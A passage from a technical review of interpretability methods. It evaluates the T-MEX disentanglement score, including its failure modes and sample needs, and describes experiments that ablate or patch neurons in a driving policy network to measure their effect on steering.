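| Fully trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Barely trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Contaminated | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

By R², the fully trained code also appears to encode factors 2 and 3, but it predicts them only because they are correlated with factor 1. T-MEX is close to 0.1, the value expected from false alarms alone when two cells should be empty and each has a 5% error rate.

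Another experiment tested whether the T-MEX score predicts errors in practical use. It used 2,400 classifiers trained to detect grooming in videos of ants, some of which had been exposed to a pathogen, and estimated the effect of exposure on grooming from the classifiers' predictions. Among classifiers with over 80% accuracy, those that failed the T-MEX test produced significantly more biased estimates (p = 0.0047). Their predictions depended on exposure even when the ants' true behaviour was the same.

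T-MEX counts violations without measuring their size. The contaminated code, which still explains 94% of factor 1, gets the worst score in the table. With enough data, even a trace of another factor counts as a full error. The result also depends on the statistical test. A test based on linear regression would miss the XOR unit, because changing B from 0 to 1 raises the output when C is 0 and lowers it when C is 1, and the two effects cancel.

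Yao and colleagues calculate T-MEX from observed data alone, although Joshi and colleagues' summary describes it as a measure of responses to interventions. When Joshi and colleagues tested it, T-MEX stayed near its ideal value for pure codes with five or more factors, however strongly the factors were correlated. It returned no value with 50 samples and needed about 500 to be reliable. They judged that it fails on missing factors and extra units, and only partly passes on correlated factors and random codes.

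T-MEX also can't use as factors the decision paths by which Wang and colleagues score policies. Exactly one path of each tree holds at any moment, so the other paths always determine whether a given path holds. Once they are known, no neuron can add information about that path, and every test would come out negative. T-MEX would need factors that don't determine one another, such as a suitable set of state variables.

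### Changing a policy's neurons

None of these measures of factors and units involves a policy's actions. Testing whether a neuron affects those actions requires changing its output and observing what the policy does. Wang and colleagues did this by removing neurons from a driving network, and found that removing one that tracked only speed had little effect on the car's driving.

Such an experiment can measure a neuron's direct effect on steering or its effect over a whole drive. The direct effect at each moment is the difference in steering when the policy receives the same recorded images with and without the change. When the policy drives the car, each altered action also changes the next image, so a small steering error may grow until the car leaves the lane, or other neurons may correct it. A neuron can therefore have a clear direct effect on steering without changing the distance covered.

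The replacement value also matters. If a neuron's output normally stays between 5 and 6, setting it to zero gives the rest of the network a value it has never received before. A crash might then show only that the network can't handle a strange input. Using the neuron's average output or a value recorded at another moment avoids this. But that neuron may then indicate a high speed while the others still indicate a low one, a combination that might never occur on the road.

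A simulator lets an experimenter connect a factor, a neuron and an action in one experiment. The experimenter takes a recorded moment, changes only the car's heading error, renders the new image, and notes each neuron's response and the new steering angle. The experimenter then runs the network on the original image again, with one neuron set to the response it gave to the new image. If the steering moves towards the new angle, that neuron passes on information about the heading error that the policy uses. If the network has memory, the experimenter also has to restore the same internal state before each comparison.
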